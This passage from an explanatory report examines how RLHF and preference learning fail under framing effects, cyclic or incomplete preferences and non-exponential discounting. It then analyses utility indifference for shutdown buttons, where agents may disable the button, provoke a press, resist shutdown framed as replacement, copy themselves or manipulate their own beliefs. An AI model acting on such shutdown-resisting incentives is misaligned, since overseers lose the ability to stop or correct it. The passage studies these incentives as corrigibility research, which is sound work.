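Nash learning also needs more computing resources. Ranking 100 answers takes 100 scores with a reward model, but 4,950 comparisons if every pair is compared. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic growth prohibitive. Standard ways of finding an equilibrium also require storing many copies of a large model, because the AI plays against a mixture of all its past versions. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the AI plays against a blend of its current and starting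 policies. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises drifting from the starting policy. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, which a neural network only approximates.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred the best Nash-MD variant to a conventional reward-trained model about 60% of the time, but a variant trained only against the starting model won 15% of the time. The researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach is better, because the two relied on different fitted models. It also didn't test whether a cycle in people's preferences had caused any problem.

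Kim and colleagues object that Nash learning can ignore minorities as completely as a reward model does. When the drift penalty is negligible, if 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B, both methods produce an AI that always answers A. If two people in a hundred switch from A to B, it always answers B. Munos and colleagues' example avoids this only because no answer in it beats both of the others. Nash learning also violates a basic requirement called monotonicity, because moving an answer up in people's rankings can make the AI less likely to give it.

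Kim and colleagues propose that the AI's probability of giving an answer should be at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer would achieve α = 1, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, yet A is the favourite of half the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues' algorithm works out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and picks a policy close to them.

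Proportionality suits questions of taste better than safety questions. If 5% of raters favoured an answer with instructions for making a nerve agent, an AI with α = 1 would give those instructions 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues include a setting that trades proportionality against picking the majority winner, but someone has to decide which setting to use for which questions.

### What happens to answers a rater cannot compare

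Raters usually have no label for a preferential gap. *RENEW* (2026) lists the available labels as 1 for a preference one way, 0 for a preference the other way, and 0.5 for "equally preferred".

Suppose a rater thinks answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, but can't say which is better overall. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests that she may combine two utilities, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety. If w drifts from day to day, she will sometimes pick A and sometimes B. If she picks each half the time, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two answers as tied.

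The error appears when one of the answers improves. Let A+ be A with a clearer opening sentence. The rater picks A+ over A 95% of the time, but still picks A+ over B only half the time. With equal data on all three pairs, the best-fitting scores put A+ above B and B above A, and the model predicts that A+ beats B 66% of the time. If nobody compared A+ with B, the prediction rises to 95%. An AI trained on either set of scores will favour A+ over B because of its clearer opening sentence, even though the rater never chose between helpfulness and safety.

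An even split can also mean that she can't tell two answers apart, just as the coffee drinker can't tell one lump of sugar from two. The labels look the same in both cases, but this one causes little trouble for a reward model, because a difference too small to notice usually matters little.

The same paper proves that a rater who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the AI, because she sometimes reverses her choice. An AI that thinks she makes mistakes and is certain what she wants will never defer to her, because it expects that letting her decide can only make the outcome worse. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an AI that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A standard reward model also provides only a single best estimate.

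### People whose preferences change with time

An AI can also learn from what people do over time, without asking them to compare answers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This requires a model of how the person discounts the future. Most work assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some fixed γ. This is the only form of discounting that guarantees time consistency. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + kt) instead.

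Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

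What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A sophisticated person foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership. A naïve person buys it but then goes home instead of exercising.

Suppose the AI knows that she is naïve and that k = 1. It still can't work out what she wants, because a very different set of rewards explains her behaviour equally well:

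| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes owning a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, buying is worth 1 to the woman at the start and exercising is worth −1 once she is a member, so the two women behave identically, even if they make random errors that follow the Boltzmann formula. But an AI that planned for them without discounting should get the first woman to exercise, for a total of 13, and leave the second alone.

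Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. In almost any environment where every episode ends, and whatever a person's true rewards are, some other rewards would lead the person to behave the same way but call for different actions from a planner that discounts exponentially. This holds even with unlimited data. The exception is a planner whose γ matches how much the person discounts the first step. For a hyperbolic discounter, this γ is 1/(1 + k), but her discounting departs from it at later steps, and the inference still fails in some environments.

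The theorem covers one environment at a time, and watching her in other environments can help show what she prefers. If she also buys memberships at a gym that has closed, she probably likes owning memberships.

In some applications, a wrong model of discounting works better than the right one. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated an AI that nudges people towards a goal such as doing physical therapy. When the AI had to learn how its environment worked, modelling hyperbolic discounters as exponential ones with a well-chosen discount factor γ gave better results than modelling them correctly. However, the people were simulated, the environments were small, and the designers specified the goal in advance, so the AI didn't have to infer what people wanted.

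### Separating what people want from their mistakes

The AI watching the gym-goer knew how she was irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how that person is irrational. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Even an AI that can predict the person's behaviour perfectly still has to work out both parts.

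They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least three simple explanations fit the woman who buys a membership and goes home:

- She wants nothing, and this is just how she acts.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at each step.
- She is perfectly irrational, always does what she wants least, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

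Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and in any reasonable programming language these three are among the shortest. They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of her biases takes much longer to write down, because it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

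Simplicity provably can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's behavior from its mirror image, which reverses both the reward function and the planner. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry because it multiplies β by the utilities, so reversing the signs of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A million comparisons would fit a population that likes helpful answers just as well as one that hates them but usually chooses the answer it likes less. Developers rule out the second by assuming that β is positive.

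Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observation alone can't justify it. Few people would dispute that β is positive, but it is harder to say which of a person's choices are mistakes, such as whether the gym-goer's error was buying the membership or going home. Asking her would help, but they point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

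## What breaks when a choice depends on wording or on the other options listed?

When people's answers depend on a question's wording, a reward model learns the effect of the wording along with the preference, and collecting more answers to the same question doesn't separate the two. Near-identical options can also make a reward model give a higher score to the answer that most people like less. Language models' answers also shift with context, so a safety test that measures a model's preferences in only one way is weak evidence of what the model would choose elsewhere.

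### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the first.

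Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the first programme.

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so description invariance requires the same answer to both versions. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer differently because they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risks when facing gains but take them when facing losses. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the students would have answered the two versions differently.

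Framing effects are easy to confuse with violations of independence, and another set of problems in the same paper shows the difference:

| Choice | Share choosing the $30 option |
|---|---|
| $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| A game that ends with nothing 75% of the time, and otherwise pays $30 for sure or gives an 80% chance of $45, with the choice made in advance | 74% |

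The second choice is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so the drop from 78% to 42% violates independence. The third choice has the same probabilities and prizes as the second, so the rise from 42% to 74% violates description invariance.

In a framing effect, only the wording of the options changes. The diner who hears about the steak violates option-set independence instead, because the list of options has changed.

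### How the question changes what raters record

Developers who collect feedback choose a question, a scale and instructions, and each choice can change the feedback they get. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two formats. In one, people rated each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and either picked the better one or called them equal. An answer rated 5 should beat an answer rated 4, but over 500 comparisons the two formats agreed only 41% of the time.

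That figure overstates the problem. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, which is unsurprising with only seven possible ratings. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the pairwise format, a fourth annotator's agreement with the majority of three others was only 63%, counting cases where just one side called a tie as half agreement.

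The feedback format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared answers in pairs, the pairwise reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings reward model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

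*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, in which the scoring rules stayed the same and only the question changed. Participants learned to play a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

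The question about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards the path that collected more points. The question about decision-making was meant to make people compare each path with the best possible play, but it did not cause a statistically significant shift in that direction. Each group had only nine people. More forceful interventions, such as displaying each path's points or training people to calculate them, had clearer effects.

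Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see the effect of wording as an opportunity. If a learning algorithm assumes that people compare paths in a certain way, developers can word the question to encourage people to compare them that way. Reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from answers to the neutral question.

For safety, the most worrying effects are on judgments of harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases where the same person scored both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0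 to much the same request in different technical language.

Some of these differences may be noise rather than effects of wording. Nobody in that dataset scored the same prompt twice, so the two can't be separated. In another dataset, some people scored identical exchanges more than once. One of them scored a "Hello" and the AI's friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That variation was probably noise from someone with no real opinion about the greeting.

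### Why more data does not help

Suppose a developer treated the students in the disease problem as raters and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. The sure programme would score ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, above the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27, below it when they were described as deaths.

With 152 answers, the first estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. A hundred times as many answers would cut this to about 0.02, but the estimate would still settle near 0.94. If d is the difference in score that the rater's preference alone would produce, and f is the effect of the wording, the fitted scores converge to

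r(A) − r(B) = d + f

and no amount of data from a single wording can separate d from f.

Using several wordings only partly solves this, because the ranking would then depend on the developer's mix of wordings. If half the raters saw each version, 47% would choose the sure programme and the gamble would score slightly higher. If more than 56% saw the version about lives saved, the sure programme would score higher.

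A developer who recorded which version each rater saw could estimate the gap between the two wordings, which is 2.21 here. But the developer still couldn't recover d, because the data don't show which version, if either, is free of distortion. Someone would have to judge which answers are mistakes, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's point about biases. A true d may not even exist. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind.

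The effect is more direct when the wording is part of the answers that raters compare. Suppose raters prefer an answer that gives a treatment's survival rate over one that gives the equivalent death rate. The reward model takes the answers as input, so it can learn to score the survival phrasing higher. Training would then make the AI use that phrasing more often, whether or not it helped patients choose.

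Such effects may not cancel out over many raters and questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in the harm dataset gave scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

The correlation doesn't show that inconsistency makes people lenient. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which alone could produce part of the correlation. Removing inconsistent raters might also remove people with genuinely more permissive views, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

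### How a duplicate option reverses the scores

Option-set independence fails most simply when two options are nearly the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), whose title abbreviates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, they choose "dog" and "cat" equally often. If "feline" is added to the list, cat lovers split evenly between two words, so "dog" gets half the choices and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have doubled, although nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

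Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds between two answers can't depend on which other answers are listed, so fitting it to people's choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of people want one type of answer, 40% want another, and the list contains two answers of the popular type and one of the other. The two popular answers get 30% of the choices each, and the third gets 40%. The best-fitting scores put the less popular type ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher. If people had compared one answer of each type, the popular type would have scored ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher.

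Xu and colleagues prove that more data makes this worse in a simple model with two types of people and two types of answer. As the dataset grows, the probability that the trained AI gives the popular type of answer falls to zero. This happens if people choose the popular type less often than its average share of the options, counting only lists that include both types. When an AI generates each list of k answers and produces the popular type with probability ζ, that share is

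F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

For pairs, F is always one half, so training doesn't push the AI away from the type most people prefer. For lists of four from an AI that already gives the popular type 80% of the time, F is about 66%. Only 60% of people choose that type, which is below F, so training pushes the AI towards the other type. An AI that starts out closer to what most people want is therefore more vulnerable to being pushed away from it.

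Xu and colleagues also showed the problem in a real reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also had GPT-4 act as the raters and told it to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. When each question came with one answer from each model, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each question came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

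The simulated raters chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time in both formats. But in the longer lists, those answers made up 75% of the options, so the theory predicts the reversal. The published experiment used one question and no human raters, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other questions.

The most common approach, showing people two answers at a time, avoids this failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers who use longer lists could convert each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this might have other flaws. In the example with three answers, whether the conversion works depends on what the raters record. If they name only their favourite, and the developer counts it as beating the other two, each popular answer beats the less popular one in only three of every seven recorded comparisons between them, so the ranking is still wrong. If they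 rank all three, each popular answer beats the less popular one 60% of the time, as it should.

Some other training methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. One of them, inclusive learning, aims to give each type of answer as often as people prefer it, but it uses the probability of each wording as that wording's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer a type of answer that can be phrased in 10 ways, and the rest prefer a type that can be phrased in 100. The trained AI then gives the more popular type only 13% of the time, instead of 60%. Longer answers can usually be rephrased in more ways, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour them.

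Everyone in these examples has a fixed ranking, and the violation comes from pooling their choices, as in a Condorcet cycle. Other people, like the diner, have rankings that change with the menu. Pairwise comparisons can't detect this, because a developer who only asks her about chicken and fish never sees what she orders when steak is also on the menu.

### What this does to tests of language models

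Developers often use language models as raters, and models can be as sensitive to the format as people are. When Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs of answers, its ratings and pairwise choices agreed only 42% of the time, a rate similar to that of the human raters. The two formats produced opposite winners in 9% of comparisons.

More recent models are also sensitive to context. Buchanan and Foster concluded from their portfolio experiments that moving an option or adding an inferior one mostly affects the strength of a model's preferences, and changes its choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

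Larger changes to the prompt can overturn a clear preference. Tak and colleagues offered a small Qwen 3 model choices between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds. With reasoning on and a neutral prompt, the model almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. When told to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to simulate anger, it sometimes gambled even when the sure amount was worth more. Reasoning improved models' scores on the axioms but also made them more sensitive to these emotional prompts.

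Researchers who survey models about their values face the same difficulty. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys that measure how closely a model's values match those of different cultures. They tested three assumptions behind these surveys:

- The result reflects the model and not the design of the survey.
- Agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
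- Prompts can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks of robustness.

The same assumptions matter for safety tests that ask a model whether it would accept being replaced, or how much it would give up to avoid some outcome. If Buchanan and Foster's results carry over from portfolios, a test that only checks which of two very different options the model ranks higher could still be informative. A test that measures the strength of a preference is less reliable, because strength changes most easily.

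Averaging over many wordings gives a steadier result, but it can hide rare dangerous answers. If a model gave a dangerous answer to 2% of the wordings of a question, its average would look reassuring, yet users would come across some of those wordings. A safety test should therefore report the worst answers as well as the average. This applies to behaviour as well as stated preferences, since a model's compliance with shutdown also varies with the wording of its prompt.

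### When wording should change the answer

Responding to wording can be rational, because wording can carry information. A student told that the first programme will save 200 people might assume that it will save at least 200, since the description leaves out the other 400. Tversky and Kahneman told the students to treat the estimates as exact, which makes this reading less likely but doesn't rule it out. A patient might also reasonably take a doctor's decision to quote a survival rate as a hint that the doctor recommends the treatment.

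The questions in the vehicle game also carry information, because they ask for different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. Winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Someone who prefers the winning ticket when asked about outcomes, and no ticket when asked about decisions, is consistent. It would be the developer's mistake if the learning algorithm treated both answers as responses to the same question.

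The emotional prompts are closer to instructions than to neutral rewordings. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model concludes that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. A separate problem is that such prompts may change the model's persona. When the researchers induced fear by altering the model's internal activations, with no mention of emotion in the prompt, the effects were smaller and less reliable.

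An experiment could separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Ask the same question in the same words several times, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
2. Ask it in different words that independent judges have agreed are equivalent, before anyone sees the answers. Only variation beyond the first step counts as an effect of wording.
3. Remove the information that the wording might carry. In the disease problem, this could mean stating both how many people live and how many die, and explaining that a coin toss decided which number comes first. An effect that disappears was probably a reasonable inference.
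4. Change something that ought to matter, to check that the person or model isn't just giving the same answer to everything.

Ghafouri and colleagues carried out a version of the last step. Their harm dataset included four pairs of similar prompts in which one was clearly more harmful. Raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases, so most raters were responding to more than surface wording. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would help developers who can't check everything.

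The objection about information doesn't apply to all framing effects. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students made two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these students, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other students saw the combined versions side by side, all of them chose the better one. No hint in the wording could justify choosing the worse combination, so the first group's choices look like a mistake.

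Consistency checks can't catch every problem with a question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater's answers could stay the same however the question is reworded, so the developer would have to ask the raters what they thought the word meant.

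## Which axioms does utility indifference need?

Utility indifference gives two futures the same expected utility, so it requires an agent that satisfies all four axioms and stays consistent over time. The calculation fails if the agent has cyclic preferences or violates independence. An agent with preferential gaps has no exact value to match, but a range of compensations can leave it with no preference about its shutdown button. A coherent agent can be indifferent to shutdown, but it will then accept some terrible bets and have no reason to keep its button working.

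### How the compensation works

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would seize the detonator first. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful betrayal, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, and the person would keep the power to stop it. Designers can make the two values equal without understanding what the AI wants, if they can read and edit its utility function.

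Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a.
2. People press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which.
3. The agent takes a second action, such as carrying on or shutting down.

The designers write a normal utility function, U_N, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. The agent then maximises a combined function:

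U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

The compensating term is the expected difference between the two:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the expected value of U_N if the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, so the compensation for shutdown should be 10. There is a 30% chance that people will press the shutdown button, unless the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to disable the button or to make sure they press it.

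| Compensation | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 |

The agent disables the button if it gets no compensation. If it gets too much, it tries to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to provoke people into pressing it. The agent is indifferent to the probability of a press only when the compensation is 10, and then it won't interfere if doing so would lower its expected utility even slightly.

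The compensation doesn't weaken the agent's obedience after the button is pressed, because f(a) depends only on the first action. If refusing to shut down scores −5 on U_S, the agent compares 10 for obeying with 5 for refusing.

The proof of indifference splits the agent's expected utility into two branches:

E[U | a] = P(press | a) × E[U | press, a] + P(no press | a) × E[U | no press, a]

The compensation makes both branches equal to E[U_N | no press, a], so the whole sum equals that too. The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

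Designers could instead penalise the agent for tampering. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would then search for forms of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

The same method can switch an AI from one goal to another. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from If Anyone Builds It, discusses the problem of getting an AI to let people change its goals, and describes the simplest version as a button that switches the AI between two utility functions. The problem also matters during training, because a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further updates (Hudson, *Corrigibility Transformation*, 2025).

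*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates such a switch with a robot at a concert. The robot's first job is to give wristbands to guests who look over 18. It then earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it maximises the total reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because that raises its expected reward per guest from about 0.5 to 0.99. A correction applied between the two jobs cancels the reward it expects from serving drinks, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

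Some simple learning algorithms need little or no correction. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting such algorithms. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available in it, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid the situations where they happen. SARSA learns from what actually happened and may learn to avoid those situations, but a small change to the algorithm fixes this. The article attributes these results to a kind of blindness that a more general AI probably wouldn't share, because it would understand what an off switch does.

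### Cycles, attitudes to risk and infinite stakes

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so they don't examine incoherent agents. The incoherent agents in the next few examples are original to this report.

Suppose an agent prefers coding to answering email, answering email to tidying files, and tidying files to coding. No utility function can represent these cyclic preferences, so the designers have no U_N to put into the formula for f(a).

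Designers might try to make an agent with cyclic preferences indifferent to shutdown by setting the compensation separately for each task. Suppose this requires 10 for coding, 9 for email and 8 for tidying. The agent prefers tidying to coding, but pressing the shutdown button gives it more compensation while it is coding. It would therefore tidy files while a press seemed unlikely, then switch to coding when it saw someone reach for the button. Changing the amounts only moves the problem to a different pair of tasks. A cycle does no damage if neither continuing nor shutting down could lead to any of the outcomes in it.

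Independence justifies splitting the expected utility into two branches. It implies that any mixture of two equally good prospects is as good as either one, so the probability of a button press doesn't matter. An agent that dislikes uncertainty for its own sake can violate independence.

Suppose an agent values any gamble at its average payoff minus 0.4 times the standard deviation. Normal operation has a payoff of 20 or 0 with equal probability. The average and the standard deviation are both 10, so the agent values normal operation at 6. The utility indifference formula sets the compensation for shutdown at the average, 10, so the agent prefers shutdown and tries to get the shutdown button pressed.

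The designers could lower the compensation to 6, so that the agent values being sure of a press and being sure of no press equally. But if the probability of a press is 50%, the agent faces a one-in-four chance of 20, a one-in-four chance of 0 and an even chance of 6. The average is 8 and the standard deviation about 7.3, so the agent values this gamble at only 5.1. It would give up as much as 0.9 to remove the uncertainty, either by disabling the button or by pressing it. Ordinary caution about money doesn't cause this problem, because a utility function can represent it by giving each extra dollar less value than the one before.

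Violations of continuity are easier to repair. For example, an agent might care so much about preventing a pandemic that nothing else could make up for even a tiny increase in the risk of one. If shutdown would increase that risk, no amount of ordinary utility would be enough compensation. But if the agent satisfies the other three axioms, the designers can score each outcome with two numbers and use the second only to break ties in the first. The compensation then becomes a pair of numbers, and the proof works for each number separately.

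The formula also assumes that the agent's comparison of the two branches doesn't depend on how they are described or on what else the agent could do. Suppose an agent scores shutdown at 0 when its instructions describe it as a pause, but at −3 when they describe it as a replacement. Compensation of 10 makes the agent indifferent under the first description, but leaves it 3 units short under the second, so it has a reason to resist. Violating option-set independence has a similar effect if a new option, such as the agent copying itself to another computer, changes how it ranks carrying on against shutting down.

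### Why the compensation has to keep changing

Even a coherent agent needs its compensation updated when its prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If the win raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 100, compensation of 10 is too small, and the agent will resist shutdown. If a setback instead cuts the value to 2, the agent will try to get its button pressed. In a realistic setting, f therefore needs a value for every possible history of actions and observations.

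A time-inconsistent agent poses a different problem, because its values change without any new information. Suppose that on Monday it values Wednesday's work at 10, but on Wednesday it values the same work at 14. If the designers fix the compensation for shutdown at 10, the agent loses 4 by its Wednesday values when it shuts down, so it resists. If they plan to raise the compensation to 14, the agent has a reason on Monday to arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed, because it would receive 14 in place of work it values at 10. No single level of compensation removes both incentives. The section on shutdown commitments covers how discounting produces such reversals.

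Recalculating the compensation can also make a consistent agent inconsistent. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the argument that Armstrong's original proposal faces a dilemma when the agent makes a series of choices. If the agent uses a newly calculated compensation each day, it disapproves today of the number it will use tomorrow. If its utility function accounts for every future recalculation from the start, anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the future compensation by the same amount. The agent then behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function and doesn't care how shutdown goes.

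The agent's beliefs also have to be consistent over time, because the compensation depends on what it expects at the moment of the switch. *Double Corrigibility* points out that an agent that expects a switch could gain by changing its own expectations first. *Example of double indifference* illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent's current goal assigns utility 1 to heads, and its goal after the switch will assign utility 1 to tails. If the agent believes the coin is fair, both goals have an expected utility of one half, and the compensation is zero. If it first makes itself certain that the coin will land heads, the expected utility seems to be 1 under the old goal and 0 under the new one, so the compensation is 1.

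By its original beliefs, the agent has gained 1 in exchange for nothing. It may do this even if its new beliefs will make it turn down a profitable bet later. The proposed remedy is a second compensation that cancels any gain the agent would get from changing its expectations. According to *Double indifference is better indifference*, the ordinary compensation is enough if the agent's estimates are "sequentially unbiased", which roughly means that its estimate today equals what it expects its estimate to be tomorrow.

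### What happens when two utility functions disagree

An incomplete preference changes what the designers should aim for. The following example is again an original illustration. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, and prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Normal operation is worth 10 on the first function and 4 on the second. Shutdown is worth 0 on both, and compensation adds the same amount to both.

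| Compensation | Shutdown is worth | Normal operation is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 10 and 4 | The agent resists shutdown |
| 7 | 7 and 7 | 10 and 4 | It has no preference |
| 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 4 | It seeks shutdown |

The formula for f(a) fails because it returns two numbers, 10 and 4, and neither makes the agent indifferent. Any compensation between them leaves the agent without a preference, but this is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because raising the compensation from 7 to 7.5 doesn't make the agent prefer shutdown. If the designers could set a separate compensation for each function, using 10 for the first and 4 for the second would restore exact indifference.

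The gap leaves more room for error. With a single utility function, the compensation has to be exactly right, or close enough that interfering with the button isn't worthwhile. Here the designers could aim for 7 and be wrong by almost 3 in either direction. If good news raised the value of normal operation to 12 and 6, compensation of 7 would still fall between the two values, so the gap would remain. If the values rose to 13 and 8, 7 would be below both and the agent would resist shutdown.

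The drawback of this tolerance is that the agent no longer firmly prefers to leave the button alone. Suppose again that the probability of a press is 30%. With compensation of 7, leaving the button alone is worth 9.1 on the first function and 4.9 on the second. If disabling it lowers utility by 0.5, disabling it is worth 9.5 and 3.5, so the agent has no preference between the two. It definitely prefers to leave the button alone only if disabling it lowers utility by 0.9 or more. A coherent agent with exactly the right compensation would leave the button alone even if disabling it lowered utility by only 0.01.

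The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses between options it can't rank. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* uses "no preference" to mean that an agent won't give up either option to gain the other, and distinguishes this from choosing at random. An agent that followed this rule would leave the button alone, because disabling it means giving something up, but one that chose at random might disable it.

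### Can an agent be both indifferent and coherent?

Soares and colleagues' agent maximises the expected value of U, so it satisfies the four axioms by construction. Indifference to shutdown therefore doesn't require incoherence. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that it does if we also want the agent to bet sensibly. The proof combines two conditions:

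- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected utility than another given shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers it.

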